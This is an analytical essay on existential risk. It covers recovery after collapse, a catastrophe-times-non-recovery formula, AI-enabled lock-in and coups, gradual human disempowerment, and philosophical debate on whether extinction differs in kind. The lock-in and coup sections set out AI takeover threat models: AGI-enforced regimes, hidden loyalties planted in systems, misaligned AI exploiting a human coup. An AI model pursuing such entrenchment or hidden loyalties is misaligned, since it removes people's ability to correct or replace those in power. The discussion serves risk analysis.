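In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez considered three catastrophes and examined whether a collapse of civilization would lead fairly directly to extinction. She counts civilization as collapsed when nearly all of the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communication systems, along with effective government, stop working for more than six months.

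| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, she expects leftover supplies to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years. During this "grace period" they could learn to farm, hunt and gather, and several tens of millions of people could then live that way indefinitely. Many would already know how, since she estimates there are one to two billion subsistence farmers today. Without such knowledge, even well-equipped people can die. The Franklin expedition's more than one hundred explorers died in the Arctic because they couldn't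 hunt as the local Inuit did.

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of initial survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. In the third case, she expects disasters over the following decades to reduce the population to tens of thousands, which leaves a fairly thin margin against extinction. But people who had lasted that long would have learned to feed themselves, and she estimates that as few as 100 to 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth.

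Much of Rodriguez's optimism comes from the number of separate groups of survivors. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be about 45 percent, but she doubts that groups that large would each be so likely to die out.

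She acknowledges that this calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. Even a 5 percent chance of something that would kill every group, such as a disease that reached them all, would raise the risk of extinction from 1 in 3,000 to at least 1 in 20. Her reasoning therefore transfers poorly to a catastrophe in which an AI system keeps working against survivors after the collapse, because it might leave no one alive, whereas a drought usually spares some people.

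Rodriguez's estimates also concern survival, and she leaves the chance of indefinite technological stagnation for separate work. People could avoid extinction for thousands of years without ever rebuilding. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is broadly optimistic that survivors would rebuild, but worries that people have already burned much of the easily accessible coal. Few people have studied any of this closely, and 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else.

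### What past collapses cannot show

Societies have often recovered from terrible losses, but every recorded collapse was regional. When Roman rule ended in western Europe, the eastern empire survived, and people elsewhere kept their own crops, crafts and books. Survivors of a global collapse could not count on learning from neighbours or trading with them. The Black Death left buildings, fields and tools intact, and most of the people it spared already lived by farming. The recovery that followed is therefore decent evidence that humanity could recover from a pandemic that killed half the population, but much weaker evidence that it could recover from a nuclear winter.

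We have better historical evidence that survivors of a collapse could return to farming than that they could industrialize again. People in several parts of the world began farming independently. Industrialization began in Britain and spread from there, so we have only one example of a society industrializing without copying another. Survivors would have the advantage of knowing that industrialization was possible, and they might find some instructions.

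The historical record is also biased, because only a species that has survived can look back on its history. We would find no past human extinctions even if our ancestors had been extremely lucky to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude only that we can't tell from past disasters whether people would recover from a future one.

### Catastrophe multiplied by failure to recover

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of a catastrophe caused or assisted by AI from the probability that people avoid permanent loss once it has happened. If *p* is the first probability and *Q* the second, then

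probability of catastrophe and permanent loss = *p* × (1 − *Q*).

They give no estimates, but a hypothetical example shows how much the chance of recovery matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the chance of recovering from it is 95 percent, the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 0.5 percent (10 percent of 5 percent). If the chance of recovery is 80 percent, the risk is 2 percent, four times as high.

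*Q*, the chance of "recovery", is the chance of avoiding all of extinction, permanent loss of the capacities that civilization needs, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. A society that rebuilt its power stations under machines it could never overrule would not have recovered in this sense. The formula leaves out permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe, for example if people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki add the probability of these losses separately to get the total risk.

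Failure to recover by a given date, say within 500 years, is an imperfect measure of *Q* because it doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Suppose there is an even chance that survivors can never restart industry, perhaps because they lack fuel, and that otherwise they have a 20 percent chance of restarting it each century. After five centuries without success, the probability that they never can has risen from 50 percent to about 75 percent. After ten centuries it is about 90 percent. A long failure to recover is therefore evidence that the collapse is permanent, but to establish this we would need to know what was blocking recovery and why nobody could remove it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that analysts who measure failure to recover by a certain date describe their results in those terms.

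People can also reduce the risk by making recovery more likely. They could store seeds and tools, keep independent communication systems, and preserve the skills to run essential services without AI. They would have to do this before the catastrophe, and the backups would be useless if they depended on the systems that had failed. These measures would not help against extinction, which people can only prevent.

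A higher *Q* does not always mean greater safety, however. Suppose the 10 percent risk consists of a 9 percent risk of a pandemic with a 99 percent chance of recovery, and a 1 percent risk of a worse disaster with a 50 percent chance of recovery. The total risk of permanent loss is 0.59 percent, and *Q* is about 94 percent. If governments eliminated the pandemic risk, *Q* would fall to 50 percent because only the worse disaster would remain. But the risk of permanent loss would also fall, to 0.5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent.

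Prevention also reduces the chance that billions of people die in the catastrophe itself, which the formula leaves out. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of recovery is 80 percent, halving the chance of catastrophe or raising the chance of recovery to 90 percent would each reduce the risk of permanent loss from 2 percent to 1 percent, but only prevention would make those deaths less likely. Better preparations for recovery may still be worth buying first if they are much cheaper.

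## Lock-in as a permanent loss that leaves survivors

Unlike extinction and collapse, lock-in need not destroy people or the things that keep them alive. A society could stay populous, and even grow richer, while its members lose every means of changing how it works. The worst form is what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. Greaves notes that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to regard some technologically enabled totalitarian takeovers as existential catastrophes.

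### How regimes have ended so far

Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and three years later Spaniards approved a democratic constitution. Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in December 1989, when Romania's army sided with the protesters. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime. Other political orders faded more slowly, as each generation believed in them less than its parents had.

William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove each of these sources of change. He assumes that people will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and that it will greatly speed up technological progress.

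A ruler's death matters less if he can leave behind a machine that decides as he would. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medical advances might also keep a human ruler alive indefinitely.

Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police refuse to suppress them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that these people can disobey. Automated forces might never disobey, and AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it begins.

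Foreign rivals disappear if one country or alliance comes to dominate the rest. They also matter less if defence becomes much easier than attack, because each regime could hold its territory indefinitely.

Values would stop drifting if rulers could choose what the next generation believes. Most new minds might be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and people might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on subjects who were certain to approve of him.

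### The 2022 stability argument

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large grantmaking foundation, relied on the possibility of lock-in when he argued that this century might be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later supplied one, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They don't claim that anyone will do this.

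MacAskill summarizes an argument that a dominant world power could use AGI to fix a constitution permanently. It would first train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It would then build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and defer to this AGI in disputes. It would store copies in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Because later systems may drift as they learn, it would periodically restart the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival powers could enforce a permanent treaty in much the same way, if each could verify the other's machines.

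Random copying errors would hardly matter. Suppose there are five copies, each with a 1 percent chance of corruption every year, and the majority repairs any copy that differs. The system fails only if at least three are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. With 21 copies, the chance of losing the majority is roughly 1 in 30 quadrillion. As with Rodriguez's groups of survivors, these figures assume that failures are independent. If the designers gave the original slightly the wrong goal, every copy would share the flaw and comparing them would not reveal it. The argument therefore depends on people being able to give an AGI the goal they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

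### Coups with fewer accomplices

A group has to gain power before it can entrench that power, and gaining it has usually required many people to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove that requirement. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer's staff might build hidden loyalties into systems that governments later rely on. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The remedies they propose include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest capabilities more widely.

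According to a reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a human coup of this kind would also make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems, and after pushing other people aside, they would have few people left to supervise those systems.

### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, households would have less to spend, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Firms and countries that kept people in charge would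 tend to lose to competitors that didn't.

The loss could be hard to see. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people control falls from nearly all of it to 2 percent. People would be about twice as rich as before but have almost no influence over what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. In either case, citizens might keep voting while politicians depended on AI systems to draft legislation and even to tell them what the law was.

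According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems might exercise power over people, weaken people's ability to obtain desirable things, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. Citizens of a rich society could still be able to buy most of what they wanted while having no say in its future.

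Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People respond to what they think is coming, as when depositors rush to withdraw money from a bank they believe is failing. He expects the spread of AI to provoke political movements, counter-movements and perhaps major conflict, so the trend may branch or reverse.

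Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist. They replied that companies made rich by AI could use the money to influence politics and public opinion. But they spend much longer on the pressures against resistance than on resistance itself, and Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to think a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely. It gives less reason to doubt that the loss would be permanent. People resist by striking, voting or disobeying orders, and these methods stop working once nobody needs their labour or obedience. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the loss is hardest to see.

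### Irreversible for whom

MacAskill thinks lock-in should not be defined as a state that nobody could leave. In some central cases, the people in power could change society whenever they liked, but they never will. Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a party, which fits these cases well. A dictatorship is reversible for a dictator who could give up power tomorrow, but irreversible for subjects who cannot remove him.

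Gradual disempowerment has no dictator, so it may be harder to tell whether anyone could still reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. A poll that found citizens had almost no influence today would establish only the first condition.

Lock-in also comes in degrees. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of society is locked in once people's uncertainty about its long-run form has fallen significantly. Suppose four systems of government each have a 25 percent chance of prevailing in the long run. An event that raises one system's chance to 40 percent settles a little of the outcome, while one that raises it to 99 percent settles nearly all of it. MacAskill accepts that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence. However,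 predictability isn't itself a loss. A democracy might be almost certain to last because its citizens keep choosing it, even though they could still change it.

### Compensation from those in power

Lock-in leaves survivors who could receive compensation. Some would gladly trade a vote they seldom used for twice their present income. Under Nozick's standard, which depends on the victim's own preferences, they would be fully compensated for as long as the income lasted.

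Survivors of lock-in could be compensated, but they would have no way to make the compensation last. A court can force a driver to pay a cyclist he injured, but after a coup the usurpers choose the judges, and any payments continue only while it suits them. After gradual disempowerment, there may be nobody to sue, because no single person or company took the power away. Weil called harm practically non-compensable when the liable party couldn't pay, whereas after lock-in the people in power could easily pay but nobody could force them to.

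Redistribution can even deepen the loss. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a government funded by its citizens' taxes depends on their work and cooperation. If it instead hands out wealth produced by AI, citizens depend on the government, and it gains leverage over them. They still recommend taxing AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

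*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with rentier states, which live mainly off oil or other resources, and argues that legislators should tax AI before governments lose their reasons to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong, since both are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. They illustrate a different problem, in which people receive a good deal of money but have very little say in how they are governed. Passing the tax early would help only if later governments couldn't repeal it, so its supporters would themselves need to lock in the tax.

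People could instead demand compensation before they gave up control, while they could still refuse. That bargain might be fair to them, but they would also be trading away their descendants' influence.

The descendants may not see that they have lost anything. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictatorship established after AGI would probably endorse it, because somebody would have designed them to. It seems wrong to conclude from this that they need no compensation, since we can't trust a standard based on the victims' preferences when the people who harmed them also chose those preferences. But contentment with a changed world isn't always suspicious. A medieval bishop would have seen modern religious freedom as a terrible loss, and hardly anyone now wants compensation for it. This contentment is presumably less suspicious because people came to accept religious freedom through argument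 and experience, and can still reject it.

Full compensation is also hard to apply to distant descendants. A takeover affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who otherwise would never have existed. If a woman born two centuries into the regime has a life worth living, the takeover hasn't made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. She can still complain that her present rulers deny her a say. That wrong happens during her lifetime, and the rulers could end it by giving up power.

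### Nothing has lasted so far

Every ancient political order has either fallen or changed a great deal, but MacAskill argues that this doesn't rule out a permanent regime. A turbulent past can lead to a stable future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. Past regimes had mortal rulers and human soldiers, so their history is weak evidence about regimes with neither. But nobody has observed an AI-enforced regime, so the case for its stability rests almost entirely on theory.

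A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling in any decade has about a 35 percent chance of surviving for a century and about 1 chance in 38,000 of surviving for a millennium. MacAskill suggests that leaders could avoid this compounding risk by using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of falling is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each later period, the chance that the regime ever falls is only about 19 percent.

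The result holds only if the leaders can keep reducing the risk. Any constant risk, however small, would eventually bring the regime down. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need an annual risk of about 7 in 10 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure in advance.

Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so its dominance would not last forever. That is true but not very reassuring. A regime with a 7 in 10,000 chance of ending each year has an even chance of lasting a thousand years, or about forty generations, which would make it irreversible for nearly everyone who lived under it.

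### Binding successors wisely

Constitutions also limit what later generations can do, often for good reasons. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. This prevents one future majority from taking away the ability of later ones to choose. Such a rule is much easier to defend than one that fixes who governs or what people must believe.

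Even a constitution with good aims could do great harm if nobody could escape its mistakes. MacAskill suggests that if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AGI-enforced institutions on its liberal ideas, the Founding Fathers would have steered the very long-term future. But their constitution required the return of people who escaped from slavery. In 1860, slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 states, more than enough to block an amendment, and abolition came only through a civil war. If an incorruptible AGI had been enforcing the constitution, and the framers had still been available to settle disputes, the slave states could have kept their veto for as long as they wanted. When people enforce a constitution, others can reinterpret, evade or overthrow it, which is sometimes the only way to correct its mistakes.

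Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Forethought's *Better Futures* similarly lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as a way to keep options open. An expiry date is useful only if whoever is in power then still needs someone else's agreement to continue. It also puts good protections at risk, because a majority might decline to renew them.

Preventing lock-in may itself require a great deal of power. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wants institutions that would stop one culture's values from entrenching themselves too early. Hanson objects that this would take a central authority strong enough to temporarily halt change and limit competition between values. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would raise the same worry. Dividing enforcement among several governments, and requiring all of them to renew it, would make such an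 authority easier to dissolve if it proved a mistake, but would also let any one of them end the protection.

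## Whether extinction differs in kind from the death of most people

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best of these outcomes and extinction the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the war with survivors is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. He predicted that most people would say it is, but he thought the second difference was much greater.

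With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them leaves 80 million survivors. Extinction adds those 80 million deaths, about 1 percent more. But Parfit pointed out that the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, so extinction might prevent nearly all of human history.

People who side with Parfit often say that extinction differs "in kind" from lesser disasters, which could mean any of four things:

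- extinction is a vastly larger loss, measured on the same scale as other losses;
- extinction destroys something unique, as Sunstein thinks the loss of a tiger species does;
- extinction ends all repair, because nobody remains to rebuild, pay compensation or learn from the mistake;
- extinction is so bad that no number of deaths could match it.

A vastly larger loss differs only in degree, though it may settle a decision as firmly as a difference in kind would. Someone can also think humanity is unique and still regard 7.92 billion deaths as the greater loss.

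### The argument from future lives

The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another 10 million years at a steady population, 500 trillion more people would live. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a conservative figure of 10^16 lives of normal length, 20 times Sagan's number.

Suppose these lives would be worth living, losing one counts as much as a death, and survivors of the 99 percent war are certain to recover. The step to extinction is then bigger if the future would contain more than 7.84 billion people, which is fewer than are alive today. On Bostrom's figure, it would still be bigger even if a lost future life counted for only a millionth of a death.

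The comparison depends heavily on how likely survivors are to recover. If they had only a 40 percent chance, and failing to recover meant losing the whole future, the 99 percent war would destroy 60 percent of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors would destroy the other 40 percent. The step from peace to the war would then be bigger than the step from the war to extinction, however many people the future might have held.

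The argument also needs the premise that an additional good life makes the world better. This premise comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most* describes a strong version that Parfit called the Simple View. On this view, anyone's existence is good in itself if their life is worth living, and the value of further lives of this kind does not diminish, however many there are.

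The Simple View makes it hard to avoid what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If 10 billion people each have an excellent life worth 100 units of well-being, the total is 1 trillion. If 2 trillion people each have a life barely worth living, at 1 unit, the total is 2 trillion. If a larger total is always better, the second population is better. Parfit found this very hard to accept and spent decades looking for a theory that avoided it.

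The argument about extinction would work with a weaker premise. Even if the value of extra lives levelled off, so that no future could be worth more than 100 billion lives, losing a future near that limit would still outweigh 7.84 billion deaths. But Parfit also objected that if the value of good lives levels off while the badness of terrible lives doesn't, a large enough population would be bad overall even if only one life in ten billion was terrible.

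Many people reject the premise that preventing future lives makes extinction worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should favour making existing people happy but be neutral about creating new happy people. If he is right, the 10^16 future lives that extinction would prevent do not add to how bad it is.

### Whether anyone loses by never existing

Jeff McMahan argued in 2024 that extinction would be the worst outcome that could practically happen, partly because of the people who would never live. He used an example from Jonathan Glover, in which everyone takes a pill that improves their lives but makes them infertile, and nobody dies early. If taking the pill is still worse than having descendants, McMahan reasoned, this must be because of the people who could have had good lives but will never exist.

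Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, that their moral status doesn't depend on whether they ever exist, and that a good life benefits the person who lives it. But she thinks McMahan also needs the claim that missing out on existence counts as heavily as a similar loss to someone who exists.

In its place, she suggests that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists at some time in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the outcome in which she lives, but if a happy child is never conceived, her loss doesn't count because she never exists in the outcome where she misses out. This explains why it could be wrong to create a miserable child without being wrong to refrain from creating a happy one.

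McMahan objects with a case about settling a distant planet. Most of the settlers' descendants would have good lives, but some would have terrible ones. If only the terrible lives count, settling the planet seems wrong, which is hard to believe. Roberts replies that each possible person would face a gamble with very good odds. Parents may take such a gamble on behalf of an existing child, so settling the planet is permissible too.

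Roberts's reply permits people to settle the planet, but she still ranks the settled planet, with its minority of miserable people, below the empty one. Any realistic human future will also contain some miserable lives. By the same reasoning, a painless extinction would seem to leave a better world than survival, even though people would be permitted to survive. That seems a serious drawback of keeping neutrality about happy lives. Still, Roberts has shown that McMahan can't infer the badness of extinction from the moral status of possible people without assuming much of what he and Roberts dispute.

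McMahan also sees a difficulty in his own position. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction may be weaker than many believe. But if it is strong, people may have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

One reply is that the reason to create a happy life is tiny for each life but adds up over 10^16 of them, so a couple could ignore it while humanity could not. Roberts answers that if enough new happy lives can outweigh a loss to someone who exists, we could make up for neglecting a child by creating enough other children. She asks whether twenty would be enough, and thinks no number would. If each new life counted for a millionth of a death, it would take more than a million to outweigh one death, which is less absurd than twenty. But anyone who uses the argument from future lives has to accept that some number of new lives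 can outweigh a death.

### The value of humanity itself

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain humanity. This gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't involve maximizing the number of happy people. Similarly, someone who loves a language may want it to survive without wanting as many speakers as possible.

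Frick's idea supports the claim that extinction destroys something unique. Humanity would survive a war that killed 99 percent of people if the survivors had descendants, so only extinction would end it. But the idea doesn't establish whether losing humanity is worse than losing 7.92 billion people. Someone could accept it and still think the difference between peace and the 99 percent war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

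It is also unclear what would have to survive. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, observes that philosophers often seem to use the word "humanity" for something like a corporate entity, separate from the people who make it up, and that Frick leaves open what its survival would consist in. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds on computers, copied long ago from human brains and psychologically much like us. Most people would probably think this very different from an empty world.

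Whether such minds count depends on why survival matters. Mogensen points out that someone who wants to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value will care how closely our successors resemble us, while someone who wants good values to govern the future may accept very strange descendants, provided they changed for good reasons. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, so an artificial superintelligence could qualify even after killing every human being. Meeting that definition would be a poor reason to deny that humanity had gone extinct in the sense most people care about.

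Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against giving humanity's existence any value beyond the welfare of future people. Suppose the future would contain a trillion lives, half barely worth living, at +1 each, and half just short of worth living, at −1 each. Total welfare would be zero, so if humanity's existence had any extra value, this future would be better than extinction.

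Fanciullo then imagines replacing the good lives with bad ones, one at a time. By the time every life is bad, he expects even Frick to prefer extinction, so Frick's preference must change at some point. If it changes with the first replacement, humanity's special value is no greater than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If it changes after a million replacements, Frick has to explain why it took a million and not a thousand, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to do so. He considers the reply that such different values can only be compared roughly, but there would still be some point at which extinction became clearly better.

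This seems to demand too much precision. People can value a cathedral without knowing exactly how high a repair bill they would accept before letting it collapse, and their uncertainty doesn't show the cathedral is worth only the pleasure its visitors get. Fanciullo's alternative gives an exact answer because it counts only welfare, but that answer depends on whether additional lives have value, which is disputed.

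### What extinction does to earlier generations

Samuel Scheffler connects extinction to the lives of people who already exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that you will live to an ordinary age but know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He also considers a world where everyone is infertile, so humanity will die out without anyone dying earlier than usual. He thinks many people in these situations would lose confidence in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in starting a project that would take decades.

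Scheffler identifies a harm that is especially tied to extinction, since the survivors of the 99 percent war could still plan for their grandchildren. But living people suffer this harm only if they know extinction is coming, so a sudden extinction would not cause it. In later work, Scheffler adds that we have reason to extend the chain of generations whatever our personal attachments, as long as people can flourish. That reason would apply to a sudden extinction too, but it brings him close to Frick's view.

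In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops the idea that extinction would interrupt what humanity has only recently begun. Humanity started abolishing legally entrenched hierarchies barely 200 years ago and discovered relativity and quantum mechanics about a century ago. Further developments could make human history as a whole more meaningful, and premature extinction would rule them out. On this view, the loss doesn't depend only on how many people would have enjoyed those developments.

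Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that if collective meaning works like meaning in an individual life, our reasons for preventing extinction would be substantially different from the ones Knutzen gives. Suppose a life becomes meaningful through active work on valuable projects. A scientist then adds meaning to her life by doing good research, whether or not her field is close to completion. Every further generation could add meaning in the same way, so this reason for survival would look much like the argument from additional welfare.

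James Lenman, in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), questions whether human history has a natural story that an early end could interrupt. He notes that humanity will die out eventually, and finds it hard to say, from an impersonal point of view, why this should happen later rather than sooner, particularly if the number of people who ever live doesn't matter. He thinks the better reasons for delay come from the concerns of particular generations. Toby Handfield likewise argues that the main reasons to delay extinction will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, which could leave our descendants with a tragic choice.

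Lenman's argument works well against people who already reject the premise that additional lives have value. But it gives people who accept that premise little reason to change their minds, since a later extinction usually means more lives. Knutzen can also answer that a project may be worth continuing even if nobody can say what would complete it.

Extinction may also wrong the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard imagine that everyone alive agrees to let humanity end. They argue that this would still wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

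Finneron-Burns replied in 2022 that it is unclear what it takes to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. A woman who died campaigning for the vote a century ago has already helped several generations, and extinction tomorrow wouldn't undo that. To say that her sacrifice needs still more beneficiaries, Kaczmarek and Beard have to assume that people benefit by coming into existence and that this benefit matters, which makes their argument less independent of population ethics than it first appears.

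### The view that only the deaths and suffering count

A person can think extinction would be the worst possible catastrophe and still deny that it differs in kind from the others. On one view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering it involves and the lives it cuts short. Each death makes the catastrophe worse, but the empty world that follows adds no further harm, because nobody remains for whom it could be bad.

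If a superintelligent AI killed everyone with engineered viruses, both Parfit and people who count only deaths and suffering would condemn the result, but Parfit would think that most of the loss lay in the future humanity would have had. If the AI killed everyone instantly and painlessly, people who count only deaths and suffering would have to decide whether early death harms the person who dies, though most of them could still call it a catastrophe.

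Now suppose the AI persuades everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the last human dies of old age about 120 years later. The deaths-and-suffering view implies that nothing is bad about this extinction if nobody suffers as a result. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed. He had no general objection to celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes."

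In practice the last generation would probably suffer a lot. Old people would have no younger ones to care for them, and Scheffler's worries about lost purpose would apply to everybody. The deaths-and-suffering view can include all of this, along with the horror of dying alongside everyone you love and knowing that nothing you care about will outlast you. But survivors of the 99 percent war would face grief, hunger and disease for years, so extinction may not involve much more suffering.

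Contractualists reach a similar conclusion about what is *wrong*, as opposed to what is bad. Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that people who never exist can't reasonably reject a principle that permits extinction, because there is nobody to have a complaint. On her account, causing extinction is wrong when it harms existing people physically or psychologically. This explains why killing everyone would be terribly wrong. However, the loss of the future could still be bad, since an outcome can be bad even if nobody has been wronged.

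### Whether the future would be good

The argument from future lives assumes that those lives would be good on balance. Mogensen notes that Parfit was cautious about this in the last book he published in his lifetime, writing that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Similarly, Toby Ord is hopeful about what people could achieve but doesn't predict that they will achieve it.

David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, because he thinks coming into existence is always a harm. On his account, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless somebody is deprived of it. He would want humanity to end through people choosing not to have children, and doesn't support killing anyone.

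Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be morally desirable, because people torment animals on a vast scale and he expects this to continue and probably grow. Mogensen adds that our treatment of animals suggests we may also mistreat digital minds, if they can suffer and we come to regard them mainly as tools. Human extinction needn't end animal life, since an engineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to kill distantly related species.

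These doubts can shrink the expected loss from extinction or even turn it into a gain. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the future is worth +100 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −100. Its expected value is +20, a fifth of what it would be if the good future were certain. If the bad future is worth −200, because suffering can be more intense than happiness, the expected value becomes −20. Multiplying these figures by the number of possible people would raise the stakes without changing whether survival was better than extinction.

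Supporters of survival can reply that later generations could learn more and change course (the option argument). This is a good reply if the people making decisions care about everyone affected. It is weaker when those affected are farmed animals or digital minds, who might suffer for centuries without any say in those decisions, and it fails if cruel values become locked in.

Such doubts weaken some of the other arguments less. The deaths of 8 billion people would be dreadful even if the future were bad, and a debt to past generations doesn't depend on the future being enormous. But Frick and Scheffler both want humanity to flourish, not just to survive, so a sufficiently bleak future would weaken their reasons as well.

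### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) were the first to test Parfit's prediction about ordinary opinion. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they surveyed 2,507 people, including members of the British and American public and Oxford students. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78 percent called human extinction bad. On average, participants rated work to reduce the risk of extinction as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care.

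In the main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes adapted from Parfit's comparison: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Schubert and colleagues chose 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent dying and everyone dying.

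Some participants saw different versions. One was about zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover unless everyone died. The "utopia" version described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even after losing 80 percent of its people. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought the step to extinction was greater.

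| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 |
| Zebras | 44.3 | 34.6 | not tested |
| Sterilization | 46.6 | 28.8 | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50.3 | 39.5 | not tested |
| Utopia | 76.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 |

Responses to the basic version matched Parfit's prediction in all three groups. In the utopia version, most people in each group instead agreed with Parfit's own view, and the reminder by itself roughly doubled the share who did. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths, neglect the long-term consequences, and care about how good the future would be.

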